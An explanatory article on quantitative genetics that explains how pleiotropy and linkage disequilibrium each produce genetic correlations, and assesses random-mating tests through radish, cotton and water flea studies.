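# How quantitative genetics tells pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium, and which of its tests carry over to neural networks

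## Two causes of a correlation between inherited traits

Quantitative genetics is the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, such as height, milk yield or blood pressure. Such traits are often correlated. For example, cows that give more milk tend to be less fertile, and bulls whose daughters give more milk tend to have less fertile daughters. Some of the correlation between traits comes from the environment, since feed and disease affect several traits at once. The rest is inherited and can arise in two ways. In pleiotropy, one genetic change affects both traits. In linkage disequilibrium (LD), separate genetic changes affect the two traits, and individuals who carry one change carry the other more often (or less often) than chance predicts.

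Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium can produce the same correlation in a population. Their effects differ when the population keeps breeding or when someone tries to change one of the traits.

### Loci, alleles and additive effects

A locus is a position in the genome, and alleles are the alternative versions of the DNA found there. Humans and cattle carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, so they have two alleles at each locus. A gamete (an egg or sperm cell) receives one copy of each chromosome. That copy usually combines parts of both originals, because the paired chromosomes swap stretches of DNA before the gamete forms. Geneticists call this swapping recombination. The recombination fraction, c, is the chance that forming a gamete separates the alleles at two loci. It ranges from 0, for loci whose alleles are never separated, to 0.5, for loci on different chromosomes.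 Loci near each other on a chromosome have a c well below 0.5 and are called linked.

Most quantitative traits depend on many loci, each with a small effect, and the standard model adds these effects up. At a given locus, let one allele have frequency p in the population and the other q = 1 − p. Each copy of the first allele adds an amount a to the trait, so people with no copies, one copy and two copies differ in equal steps. The sum of these effects over all loci is the individual's additive genetic value, or breeding value. The trait also has an environmental part. Walsh (2016) gives the basic model as P = G + E, where P is the phenotype, G is the genetic value and E is the effect of the environment.

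The model can be useful even if genes do not behave this simply. An additive effect is the slope of a regression of the trait on the number of copies of an allele, and *Genomic Heritability* points out that one can define such a regression however the genes interact. Interactions between alleles or between loci go into the residual.

The genetic correlation of two traits is the correlation between their additive genetic values across a population. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, contrasts it with the phenotypic correlation, which researchers can measure directly from the traits and which mixes genetic and environmental causes. For several traits, geneticists put the additive genetic variances and covariances in a table called the G matrix, with the variances on the diagonal. The genetic correlation of two traits is their covariance in this matrix divided by the square root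 of the product of their variances.

### Linkage and linkage disequilibrium

Take one locus with alleles A and a, and another with alleles B and b. If the alleles combined at random, the share of gametes carrying both A and B would be the product of their separate frequencies. D measures the departure from that:

D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B)

A positive D means that A and B occur together more often than chance predicts, and a negative D means that they do so less often. D is also a covariance, as the course text *Selection at two loci* stresses, so it can be used directly in formulas for traits. The size of D depends on how common the alleles are, so geneticists often also report the squared correlation r², which *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium* defines as D² divided by p(A)(1 − p(A))p(B)(1 − p(B)).

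The term "linkage disequilibrium" is misleading. Linkage describes where two loci lie on a chromosome, while LD describes which alleles tend to occur together in a population. Tightly linked loci can have a D of zero, and loci on different chromosomes can have a large D, as *Application of Association Mapping to Understanding the Genetic Diversity of Plant Germplasm* also notes. *Selection at two loci* calls the term "rather unfortunate" and considers "gametic phase disequilibrium" more apt, though almost nobody uses it.

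Mixing two populations can create LD even between unlinked loci. Suppose that A and B each have a frequency of 0.9 in one population and 0.1 in another, and that the alleles combine at random within each population, so that D is zero in both. In a pool of equal numbers from the two, A and B each have a frequency of 0.5, but AB gametes make up 0.41 of the total, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. D is therefore 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16, even if the loci are on different chromosomes.

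*Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) describes several sources of long-range LD, including population structure of this kind. Another is natural selection toward an optimum, which favours individuals whose trait-raising alleles at some loci offset trait-lowering alleles at others. This makes D negative between alleles that push the trait in the same direction. Mate choice can also create LD. If tall people marry tall people, their children inherit height-raising alleles from both parents, and those alleles become associated across the genome.

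Non-random mating also occurs across traits. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* found that one partner's mental health condition correlated about as strongly with a different condition in the other partner as with the same condition (median correlations of 0.13 and 0.14). Children of such couples tend to inherit a liability to both conditions, which raises the genetic correlation between the conditions in the next generation even if no gene affects both. If this mating pattern stops, recombination weakens the association over the generations.

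### Splitting the covariance into two parts

We can use D to separate the two causes algebraically. Let xᵢ be the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a chosen allele that an individual carries at locus i. Let aᵢ be the effect of each copy on trait 1 and bᵢ its effect on trait 2. The additive genetic values are then G₁ = Σ aᵢxᵢ and G₂ = Σ bᵢxᵢ. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, one from each sum (Walsh's 2016 notes give this rule), so we only need to find the covariance of xᵢ with xⱼ.

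When i and j are the same locus, that covariance is just the variance of the copy number. An individual receives two alleles, one from each parent, and under random mating these are independent draws with variance pq each, which gives 2pq. When i and j are different loci, each of the two gametes contributes a covariance of D, which gives 2D. Hence:

Cov(G₁, G₂) = Σ 2pᵢqᵢaᵢbᵢ + Σ 2Dᵢⱼaᵢbⱼ

The first sum runs over loci, and a locus adds to it only if it affects both traits. This is the pleiotropic part. The second sum runs over all pairs in which one locus affects trait 1 and a different locus affects trait 2, and a pair adds to it only if D is not zero. This is the LD part. (If mating is not random, the allele from one parent can also correlate with an allele at another locus from the other parent. Veller and Coop call this trans-LD, and it contributes a further term of the same form.)

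Researchers can separate the two causes directly in a computer simulation. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* measures the covariance in 500 simulated populations of 1,000 individuals each, then measures it again after shuffling the alleles among the individuals of each population. Shuffling removes LD, so the remaining covariance is due to pleiotropy, and the difference between the two measurements is due to LD. In asexual populations that had evolved under correlated environmental changes, pleiotropy accounted for most of the covariance, and LD reduced it slightly. Researchers can't shuffle alleles this way in real populations, such as a herd of cattle, so they need less direct methods.

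In the simplest case without pleiotropy, locus A affects only trait 1 and locus B affects only trait 2. Each copy of A or B adds one unit to its trait, and all alleles have a frequency of 0.5. Each trait then has a genetic variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The pleiotropic part of the covariance is zero and the LD part is 2D, so the genetic correlation is 2D/0.5, or 4D.

| D | AB gametes | Ab gametes | aB gametes | ab gametes | Genetic correlation |
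|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

If a single pleiotropic locus that adds one unit to each trait replaces the two loci, both variances are still 0.5, the covariance is also 0.5, and the genetic correlation is 1, the same as for two separate loci with D = 0.25. Pleiotropy can also produce the intermediate correlation found with D = 0.15. Five pleiotropic loci of equal effect give a correlation of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 if four push the traits in the same direction and one pushes them in opposite directions. When the effects are scaled so that each variance is 0.5, the covariance is 0.3, and the whole G matrix is identical to the one for D = 0.15.

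So measuring a population's traits at a single time cannot distinguish the two causes, however large the sample or exact the measurements. Knowing the DNA at the two loci does not necessarily help either. At D = 0.15, a fifth of the gametes are Ab or aB, and a geneticist who already knew which loci to examine could study the individuals that carry them. There are no such gametes at D = 0.25, where every gamete with A also has B, so the effects of A and B cannot be separated.

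Breeders produce this situation whenever they cross two inbred strains. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* (a QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a stretch of genome statistically associated with variation in a trait) analyzes a backcross, in which the offspring of two strains mate with one of the parental strains. If a different single locus governs each trait and the two loci have effects in the same direction, the genetic correlation is 1 − 2c, where c is the recombination fraction between the loci. The correlation is 0.6 when c is 0.2, and 1 when the loci never recombine. If the effects point in opposite directions, the correlation has the same size but is negative.

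### Shared genes without a correlation

Conversely, a low genetic correlation does not show that two traits have separate genes. Carey (1988), in *Inference About Genetic Correlations*, examined the common practice of reading the correlation as the share of loci that two traits have in common. Carey's model contains no LD, so all of the genetic covariance comes from pleiotropy. This reading is sound if all loci contribute equally to the variance and every shared locus affects both traits in the same direction. The correlation is then n/√((n + n₁)(n + n₂)), where n is the number of shared loci and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of loci that affect only trait 1 and only trait 2. For example, if the traits share three loci and each has two more of its own, the correlation is 3/5.

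Without those assumptions, the correlation can take any value, including zero. Suppose one locus raises both traits by one unit per copy, while a second raises trait 1 by one unit and lowers trait 2 by the same amount. With allele frequencies of 0.5, the first locus contributes 0.5 to the covariance and the second contributes −0.5. The genetic correlation is zero even though both loci affect both traits. Carey treats this possibility as obvious, credits it to Falconer's 1981 textbook, and doubts whether effects of opposite sign matter much in biology. Such effects certainly exist. For example, *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) mentions variants associated with a higher risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and a lower risk of rheumatoid arthritis.

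Carey was more interested in how low the correlation could fall when no signs differ. The simulations gave two traits the same 25 loci and 10,000 sets of allele frequencies, and every allele that raised one trait also raised the other. Only the sizes of the effects varied. When the loci ranked in the same order of importance for both traits, the genetic correlation averaged 0.98. When the order was random, the average was 0.88 if the loci had nearly equal effects and 0.44 if a few loci had large effects on each trait. In the latter case, single runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.89. The correlation in this model can be exactly zero only if some signs are opposite, because otherwise every term in the sum is positive, but 0.10 is low enough to wrongly suggest that the traits share few loci when they share all of them.

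Carey uses development as an example of how this could go wrong. If the same loci acted throughout childhood, but those with large effects early on had small effects later and vice versa, the genetic correlation between a trait at two ages could be close to zero. A researcher might then conclude that new genes had switched on.

Correlations among several traits can also mislead. Suppose each pair of traits in a set of four shares some loci, but no locus affects more than two of the traits. The correlations can still all be roughly equal, which makes it look as if one common genetic factor affects all four traits.

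Carey therefore distinguishes two kinds of pleiotropism. Traits show biological pleiotropism if they physically depend on the same genes, and statistical pleiotropism if knowing what an allele does to one trait helps to predict what it does to the other. A genetic correlation is evidence about the statistical kind, but researchers still conflate the two. *Glycated Serum Protein Genetics and Pleiotropy with Cardiometabolic Risk Factors*, for instance, equates a genetic correlation of zero with "no pleiotropy" and a correlation of 1 or −1 with "complete pleiotropy". However, the correlation can be zero because pleiotropic effects cancel, and it can be 1 or −1 when the traits depend on two separate loci with D = 0.25. A negative contribution from LD can also offset a positive one from pleiotropy and hide both, a possibility that Carey's model leaves out.

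### Pleiotropy of a gene and of a single DNA change

Whether a correlation counts as pleiotropy depends on what counts as one genetic change. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, start from the usual definition, a single gene affecting multiple traits, and complain that people use the word in too many senses. In phenylketonuria, a classic case cited in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, a defect in one gene leads to symptoms as different as lighter skin and mental disorders. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* instead defines pleiotropy by the single mutation, and argues that this is what people generally mean even when they speak of genes. Neither definition specifies how the effects come about, so one trait may change only because the other did.

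The definitions can classify the same case differently because a gene can be thousands of DNA letters long. One change in it may affect trait 1, and another change a few hundred letters away may affect trait 2. The gene is then pleiotropic although neither change is, and any correlation that the two changes produce comes from LD over a very short distance. There is evidence that this happens. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* maps the genetics of yeast growth under ten conditions and reports a small number of highly pleiotropic loci whose effects varied greatly between conditions. Several closely linked variants in the same gene might explain the variation, but the experiment, though large, could not map every variant to a single letter. Chebib and Guillaume also point to work on fruit flies in which neighbouring variants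 within one gene affect different traits and show no LD, because recombination has separated them.

Chebib and Guillaume consider the extreme case of two adjacent DNA letters, one affecting each trait. Recombination would almost never separate them, but they still differ from a single pleiotropic letter in how new mutations affect the traits. If a given letter mutates with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per generation, one pleiotropic letter changes both traits with that probability. Two separate letters would both have to mutate in the same generation, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Chebib and Guillaume conclude that pleiotropy makes most sense at the level of the single mutation. The covariance formula has to be read the same way, with each variable site in the DNA as its own locus.

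The gap in mutation rates affects how much correlation each cause can sustain. In *Genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding* (1984), Lande modelled two traits with separate genes and showed that selection for particular combinations could maintain a genetic correlation through LD alone. Lande regarded tightly linked pairs of loci as nearly equivalent to pleiotropic loci. Chebib and Guillaume checked this by simulating populations of 5,000 randomly mating individuals over 50,000 generations, with selection that strongly favoured matching values of the two traits. They compared 120 pleiotropic loci with 120 pairs of loci that never recombined. When each locus mutated once in a thousand generations and mutations had large effects, the genetic correlations were similar, at 0.68 with pleiotropy and 0.64 with linked pairs. At one mutation in a hundred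 thousand generations, which is closer to what biologists measure, the correlation was 0.61 with pleiotropy and 0.03 with linked pairs.

A strong correlation that has lasted a long time in a randomly mating population is therefore a reason to suspect pleiotropy, but it is far from proof. In the same simulations, many loci packed closely together could maintain a sizeable correlation without pleiotropy. The result also does not apply to correlations that people renew in every generation by their choice of partners.

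### Why the cause matters

A correlation due to LD lasts only as long as something maintains the association between the alleles. A correlation due to pleiotropy doesn't need that association and tends to last longer. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, a study of leaf and flower traits in the white campion, adds two qualifications. LD can stop contributing even without recombination, if one of the alleles replaces all others at its locus, so that the locus no longer varies. And pleiotropic correlations can shift quickly when few alleles are involved or their effects conflict. In the example of cancelling effects, if the allele with opposite effects falls in frequency from 0.5 to 0.1, its locus contributes −0.18 to the covariance instead of −0.5, and the genetic correlation rises from zero to 0.47 without any new mutation or change in the alleles' effects.

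The cause of a correlation determines which improvements a breeder can make. In a herd where high milk yield and low fertility go together, selecting for yield will lower fertility at first under either cause, which geneticists call a correlated response. If the cause is LD, recombination will eventually produce animals with the high-yield allele and without the low-fertility one, and the breeder can build on those. If the same alleles raise yield and lower fertility, no such animals will appear, and the breeder has to look for other loci where the trade-off is milder. In wild populations too, a strong genetic correlation can keep two traits from both reaching the values that selection favours.

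The distinction matters in medicine because a treatment that alters a gene involved in one disease may also affect another. Chebib and Guillaume use the spondylitis variants as an example. If a single variant raises the risk of spondylitis and lowers the risk of rheumatoid arthritis, "repairing" it would make spondylitis less likely but rheumatoid arthritis more likely. If two neighbouring variants in LD are responsible, a therapy could correct the one that affects spondylitis and leave the other alone.

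## Random mating as a test

Recombination breaks down LD but does not affect pleiotropy, so a geneticist can tell the two apart by letting a large population mate at random for several generations, without selection on the traits, and then measuring the genetic correlation again. If the correlation has shrunk, at least part of it probably came from LD. If it has not, the cause is pleiotropy or loci so close together that recombination has rarely separated them. The number of generations needed depends on the recombination fraction.

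### How fast LD decays

Take two loci with alleles A and a at one and B and b at the other. When an individual forms a gamete, there is a chance of 1 − c that the alleles at the two loci stay together. Such a gamete copies one of the two gametes that formed the individual, so it is AB with probability p(AB). With probability c, recombination joins an allele from the mother's gamete to an allele from the father's. Under random mating those two gametes are independent draws from the population, so the result is AB with probability p(A)p(B). The frequency of AB gametes in the next generation is therefore:

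p′(AB) = (1 − c)p(AB) + c p(A)p(B)

In a large population without selection, p(A) and p(B) stay the same. Subtracting p(A)p(B) from both sides gives D′ = (1 − c)D, and after t generations:

D(t) = D(0)(1 − c)^t

The result goes back to Robbins (1918), in *Some Applications of Mathematics to Breeding Problems III*. Geneticists also work backward from it. *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited* describes a method that uses the fraction of LD remaining between a disease allele and a nearby marker to measure how close together they are.

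The table shows the formula's results for nine generations of random mating. The third column uses the earlier example, in which two loci with D = 0.15, each affecting one trait, gave a genetic correlation of 0.6.

| Recombination fraction c | LD left after nine generations | Genetic correlation, starting from 0.6 | Generations needed to halve LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.23 | 7 |
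| 0.01 | 91% | 0.55 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.59 | 693 |

Nine generations are thus plenty for loci on different chromosomes and almost useless for loci with a c of 0.001.

In real traits, the LD part of the covariance is a sum over many pairs of loci, and each pair's contribution shrinks at its own rate. If all the pairs push the correlation in the same direction, it falls quickly at first, as the unlinked pairs lose their LD, and then levels off. The remaining correlation comes from pleiotropy and from LD between closely linked loci. The correlation also depends on the variances of the traits, which can change too, because LD between two loci that affect the same trait adds to or subtracts from its variance. This makes the covariance worth checking as well as the correlation.

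The population has to be large because chance changes allele frequencies in a small one, which can shift a pleiotropic correlation too. Geneticists measure the strength of chance by the effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. The expected fraction lost per generation is 1 divided by twice the effective size. Over nine generations, the expected loss is less than 1% with an effective size of 600 and about 20% with an effective size of 20.

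### Wild radish

Jeffrey Conner ran this test on wild radish in *Genetic mechanisms of floral trait correlations in a natural population* (2002). Wild radish suits the test because it is an obligate outcrosser (Weitzman 2002, *Radish correlations and constraints*), so every seed has two different parents. Starting from a natural population, Conner put two large replicate populations, each with an effective size of about 600, through nine generations of enforced random mating with relaxed selection. The correlations among six floral traits did not change, and Conner concluded that pleiotropy caused them.

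Two of the traits are the length of the filaments, the stalks that carry the pollen-bearing anthers, and the length of the corolla tube, the narrow tube at the base of the petals. In *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation*, Conner, Karoly and colleagues (2011) estimated the genetic correlation between these lengths at 0.85, with a standard error of 0.06. They used 1,133 offspring of 50 fathers, each crossed with four mothers.

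Conner found no sign of LD between loci for filament length and loci for tube length, although there was good reason to expect it. Selection for matching lengths can create such LD, and field measurements showed this selection in two years out of three. The difference between the two lengths determines how far the anthers stick out of the flower. Sweat bees, the most common visitors in the upper Midwest, remove the most pollen when the anthers are in an intermediate position, which favours plants whose filaments and tubes match. Honey bees and cabbage butterflies remove more pollen the further the anthers protrude, which may be why the pattern varied between years.

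The result is evidence against LD between loosely linked loci as the sole source of the correlation, but it can't rule out LD between tightly linked ones. If the correlation of 0.85 had come entirely from LD between unlinked loci, nine generations would have reduced it to almost nothing. At a c of 0.1 it would have dropped to 0.33, which would also have been hard to miss. At a c of 0.01, however, it would have dropped only to 0.78, and a standard error of 0.06 is too large to distinguish that drop from chance. If the final estimate was about as precise as the first, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.08. The correlation would then have had to fall by roughly 0.17 to stand out, as it would at a c of about 0.025.

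The experiment is strong evidence against loosely linked loci as the main source of this correlation, but much weaker evidence against tightly linked ones. In 2011, Conner and colleagues were more careful about this than Conner had been in 2002, and attributed the correlation to "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage". They add that loci which rarely recombine evolve much like a single pleiotropic locus, so both would constrain evolution in a similar way. (They went on to select directly against the correlation in the same plants.) Tight linkage is also less plausible if many loci are involved, because the loci for filament length would need close neighbours that affect the tube, as in the clusters known as supergenes.

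### Cotton

Cotton breeders have used random mating for decades, with a different result. They want plants that yield a lot of strong lint (the fibre that the gin separates from the seed), but high-yielding cotton tends to have weaker fibre. Gutiérrez, Bowman and colleagues (2006) summarize two older experiments in *Development of Random-mated Populations Using Bulked Pollen Methodology*. In 1967, Miller and Rawlings reported that intermating had changed the correlation between yield and fibre strength from −0.34 to 0.05. In 1971, Meredith and Bridge reported a change from −0.54 to −0.38 after only two cycles.

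The first result looks like LD. The correlation almost disappeared within a few generations, so it must have come mostly from unlinked or loosely linked loci. The slightly positive final value could be due to chance, or to a small positive contribution from pleiotropy that the LD had hidden.

The second result is ambiguous. Two cycles left 70% of the original correlation. If all of it came from LD and every pair of loci had the same c, then (1 − c)² = 0.70 and c is about 0.16. But a mixture fits equally well. LD between unlinked loci falls to a quarter in two generations, so an LD part of −0.21 would shrink to −0.05. Add a constant pleiotropic part of −0.33 and the total goes from −0.54 to −0.38. Many other mixtures would do the same. More cycles would have helped, because the two explanations make different predictions later on:

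| Cycles of random mating | LD only, c = 0.16 | Pleiotropy plus LD between unlinked loci |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 4 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| 10 | −0.09 | −0.33 |

These figures assume constant variances and no sampling error. With realistic errors, even four cycles might not separate −0.27 from −0.34.

The correlation may have persisted in radish and faded in cotton because the traits differ, but the populations also have different histories. Conner's radishes came from a wild, outcrossing population, where long-term recombination would already have removed any LD between loosely linked loci unless selection kept renewing it. The cotton experiments began with crosses between strains. A cross creates LD in the same way as the mixture of two populations described earlier, because each strain brings its own alleles at the loci where the strains differ. Cotton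 also mostly fertilizes itself, so plants carry two identical alleles at most loci. Recombination between identical stretches of DNA changes nothing, so combinations of alleles that happened to exist in a strain can last.

Occasional self-fertilization during the experiment is a fairly minor problem. Gutiérrez and colleagues cite a calculation by Miller and Rawlings that a population with half selfing and half random mating has 17% less effective recombination than one with complete random mating.

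Gutiérrez and colleagues tested a method for making cotton mate at random. Breeders tap pollen from many flowers into a beaker, blow air through it to mix it, and apply it to flowers whose own anthers they have removed. To check the mixing, the researchers combined pollen from ordinary plants with a little pollen from plants that lack the usual glands, then counted the glandless seeds. They found 186 over the whole experiment, close to the expected 181. But three of the five separate mixtures departed from the expected ratio by more than chance would usually allow, one with too many glandless seeds and two with too few. The method probably comes close to random mating if breeders repeat it over many flowers and days, but a single batch of pollen can be quite uneven.

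McCarty, Jenkins and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Cotton Populations for Agronomic and Fiber Traits after Different Cycles*, used this method on a larger scale. They crossed 11 varied parents in all 55 combinations, put the resulting populations through one to four cycles of random mating, and grew them all in the same year. The correlation between fibre length and fibre strength was 0.69 without random mating, 0.46 after one cycle, 0.31 after two, and no longer significant after three. A c of about 0.33 would produce this decline. The correlation between fibre length and uniformity fell more slowly, from 0.75 to 0.50 over four cycles. Some correlations rose, such as the one between fibre strength and elongation, which went from 0.12 to 0.30 over four cycles. The correlation between lint yield and the yield of unginned cotton stayed at 0.99, but this is not evidence about genes, because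 McCarty and colleagues calculated lint yield from the yield of unginned cotton.

McCarty and colleagues take the general decline in correlations as evidence that random mating had broken up blocks of linked loci, but their design could also have produced it. They measured correlations across the averages of the 55 populations, and in every cycle they pollinated all 55 with the same mixture of pollen, which made the populations more alike. The standard deviation of fibre strength across populations fell from 1.91 to 0.86. As the real differences shrink, measurement error and chance account for a larger share of the remaining variation, and the correlations weaken even if pleiotropy causes them. A better test would measure genetic correlations among individuals of known parentage within each generation, as in the original radish estimate.

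### How selection renews LD

The test requires relaxed selection because selection can replace the LD that recombination removes. Suppose bees favour radish flowers whose filaments and tubes match in length, allele A lengthens the filament, and allele B lengthens the tube. Plants with both A and B, or with neither, leave more offspring than plants with only one. AB and ab gametes become more common than expected by chance, and D rises. Geneticists call this kind of selection correlational because it favours a combination of trait values rather than a high or low value of either trait.

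Selection and recombination eventually balance. As a rough model, let selection add a constant amount δ to D in each generation, after which recombination removes a fraction c of the total. D then settles at:

D = δ(1 − c)/c

With δ = 0.002, this gives D = 0.002 for unlinked loci, 0.018 for c = 0.1 and 0.198 for c = 0.01. In the two-locus example, where the genetic correlation is 4D, the correlations are 0.01, 0.07 and 0.79. The last figure is too high because the gain shrinks as mismatched combinations become rare. Selection this weak has almost no effect on unlinked loci but a large effect on tightly linked ones.

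Lande's model of two traits with separate genes gives a similar result under more realistic conditions, with ten loci for each trait and mutation supplying new variation. Selection strongly favoured matching values of the two traits (0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1). The genetic correlation settled at 0.028 with free recombination between the loci for different traits, but at 0.627 when each locus for one trait was completely linked to a locus for the other. High inbreeding had the same effect as complete linkage, because recombination can change gene combinations only in individuals that carry two different versions at both loci, and such individuals are rare under inbreeding.

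In a population that has mated at random for a long time, LD can produce a strong and stable correlation only if the loci are tightly linked, and nine generations do not separate tightly linked loci. The random mating test therefore works best on LD that arose recently, for example through a cross, or that depends on a continuing pattern of mate choice.

LD can persist in the wild for hundreds of generations despite recombination. *Long‐Term Maintenance of Complex Chromosomal Inversion Polymorphism in Drosophila mediopunctata* compares fruit flies sampled in the 1980s with flies sampled in 2015 and 2016, about 339 generations later. It tracks associations between inversions, stretches of chromosome that have flipped end to end. The recombination fraction between them was 0.003 in females, and male fruit flies do not recombine, so the average was 0.0015. By the decay formula, about 60% of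 the LD should have remained, but for one common combination of inversions, D rose slightly, from 0.231 to 0.243. Recombination alone cannot explain the rise, and selection is the most obvious candidate. Someone who saw only the two samples and assumed there was no selection would have concluded that the association was permanent.

Migration can have the same effect. In simulations by Chebib and Guillaume, migrants from a population with correlational selection raised the genetic correlation in a population without such selection, and more migrants raised it further. An experimenter therefore also has to keep out stray pollen.

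### Is complete linkage as good as pleiotropy?

Lande regarded tightly linked loci as nearly equivalent to pleiotropic ones. In the model, the genetic correlation maintained by complete linkage depends only on the strength of correlational selection, ρ, and not on the number of loci or the mutation rate. The correlation is ρ/(1 + √(1 − ρ²)), which is 0.63 when ρ is 0.9. If Lande was right, a correlation that survives random mating could just as well come from complete linkage as from pleiotropy, and we could not tell which from its strength.

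Chebib and Guillaume's simulations suggest that it often is a guide. In the comparison described earlier, of 120 fully linked pairs with 120 pleiotropic loci, the mutations had large effects. The results for small effects are less one-sided:

| Mutations per locus per generation | Size of effects | Correlation, fully linked pairs | Correlation, pleiotropic loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Small | 0.42 | 0.43 |
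| 1 in 1,000 | Large | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Small | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Large | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Each new mutation at a linked pair of loci changes only one trait, so selection can favor a combination of changes only after suitable mutations at both loci have ended up on the same chromosome. Lande's model instead treats the mutations as if they could change both traits at once, in any combination.

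The two kinds of loci behave alike when mutations are frequent. Chebib and Guillaume put the threshold at about one mutation per locus in 10,000 generations for mutations with small effects, and about one in 1,000 for those with large effects. These rates are high. At 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA letter per generation, even a locus of a thousand letters would mutate only about once in 100,000 generations. A longer stretch of DNA mutates more often, but recombination also has more places to separate the variants inside it.

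Linked loci can also produce as strong a genetic correlation as pleiotropic loci if many of them sit close together, because a mutation in one pair of loci can then combine with a mutation in a neighbouring pair. For rare mutations with large effects and weak selection, Chebib and Guillaume estimate that the loci would have to be less than roughly 10,000 DNA letters apart. Stronger correlational selection would allow larger distances.

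In the third row of the table, where mutations were rare and had small effects, even the pleiotropic loci maintained a correlation of only 0.08. Chance changes in a finite population pull the genetic correlation toward the correlation between new mutations' effects on the two traits, which was zero in these simulations. A weak correlation is therefore not evidence against pleiotropy. The contrast between 0.03 and 0.61 also doesn't apply to a cotton cross, where the LD is present from the start because the breeder created it.

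Chebib and Guillaume also examined how often LD looks like pleiotropy in a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which searches the genome for variants associated with a trait. They sampled 1,000 simulated individuals and tested each causal variant against each trait separately. A false positive was a variant that affected only one trait but had a significant association with both. With frequent mutations, the false-positive rate was 6.5% for small effects and 9.4% for large ones. With rare mutations, it was 18.5% for small effects and 7.4% for large ones. (The article's text links the 18.5% to a high mutation rate, but its table of results lists it under the low one.)

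In the simulations with the 18.5% rate, the genetic correlation between the traits was almost zero (0.002), but LD within the pairs was strong, with an average r² of 0.38. Presumably D was positive in some pairs and negative in others, so their contributions to the overall correlation cancelled out. LD can make single loci look pleiotropic even when the traits are uncorrelated, and a random mating test that tracks only the overall correlation would miss this LD. The opposite error was much more common, with the simulated studies missing between 58% and 82% of the variants that affected both traits. Larger samples reduced misses but increased false positives.

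### Water fleas in four lakes

Researchers can also compare populations that already differ in how often they recombine, instead of imposing random mating. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, did this in four similar lakes in southwest Michigan with a water flea that usually reproduces by cloning and occasionally by sex. In Bristol and Little Long, 6% of clones never invested in sexual reproduction, compared with 36% in Pine and 45% in Warner.

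From each lake they isolated 600 females, let them found clonal lines in the laboratory, and picked out about ten lines with the largest and ten with the smallest bodies at maturity. They then measured how the large and small lines differed in other traits, such as growth and number of offspring. The expected pattern depends on the cause of the correlation:

- If the same pleiotropic genes vary in every lake, the differences should be unrelated to the amount of sex.
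- If the correlation comes from LD that arose by chance, recombination should have eroded it more in the lakes with more sex, so the differences there should be smaller. The relationship between the traits should also vary from lake to lake.
- If selection maintains LD, the outcome could go either way. Sex breaks up good combinations of alleles, but it also creates new ones, and in water fleas the new ones can then spread by cloning without further recombination. If creation outweighs destruction, the differences should be larger in the lakes with more sex.

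The differences were larger in the lakes with more sexual reproduction. This was clear for body size at the fourth clutch and total number of offspring, somewhat less clear for adult growth rate, and only a tendency for size at birth and population growth rate. The interval between clutches showed the opposite trend, but not significantly. Dudycha and colleagues conclude that selection is a major cause of these correlations, but allow that pleiotropy may contribute.

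Their measurements leave more room for pleiotropy than this suggests. Body size itself, the trait they had selected on, also differed more between the large and small lines from the lakes with more sex:

| Lake | Amount of sex | Gap in size at maturity (mm) | Gap in offspring over four clutches | Extra offspring per 0.1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | More | 0.33 | 29.2 | 8.8 |
| Little Long | More | 0.35 | 25.4 | 7.3 |
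| Pine | Less | 0.25 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Warner | Less | 0.11 | 11.9 | 10.8 |

A bigger gap in size should bring a bigger gap in offspring under any of the explanations. When the gap in offspring is divided by the gap in size, the lakes are no longer ordered by the amount of sex. Warner has the highest ratio and Pine the lowest. In their own analysis, Dudycha and colleagues found no significant variation between lakes in how the other traits changed with body size, except for size at birth. That fits both pleiotropy and selection for the same combination of traits in every lake. With only two lakes of each kind, some other difference between the lakes could also explain the pattern.

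The study is evidence against LD that arose by chance, which should have produced the opposite result. It also shows that more recombination doesn't always weaken a correlation when selection is acting.

### Tight linkage, low power and hidden selection

Random mating breaks down LD too slowly to be a practical test when linkage is very tight. At a c of 0.001, LD takes nearly 700 generations to halve, and for two neighbouring DNA letters it would take far longer than any experiment. In 1984, Lande thought that for genes of small effect it was not generally possible to distinguish pleiotropy from LD between tightly linked loci. Researchers could not yet read DNA cheaply and search large numbers of offspring for the rare recombinants.

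Low statistical power is a more common problem. Genetic correlations are hard to estimate, and the radish figure was unusually precise. Suppose a study estimates a correlation of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, and repeats the measurement with the same precision after random mating. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.21. Even if the second estimate were zero, the change would not be statistically significant. A report of "no significant change" means little unless it includes how large a change the study could have detected, and for which values of c.

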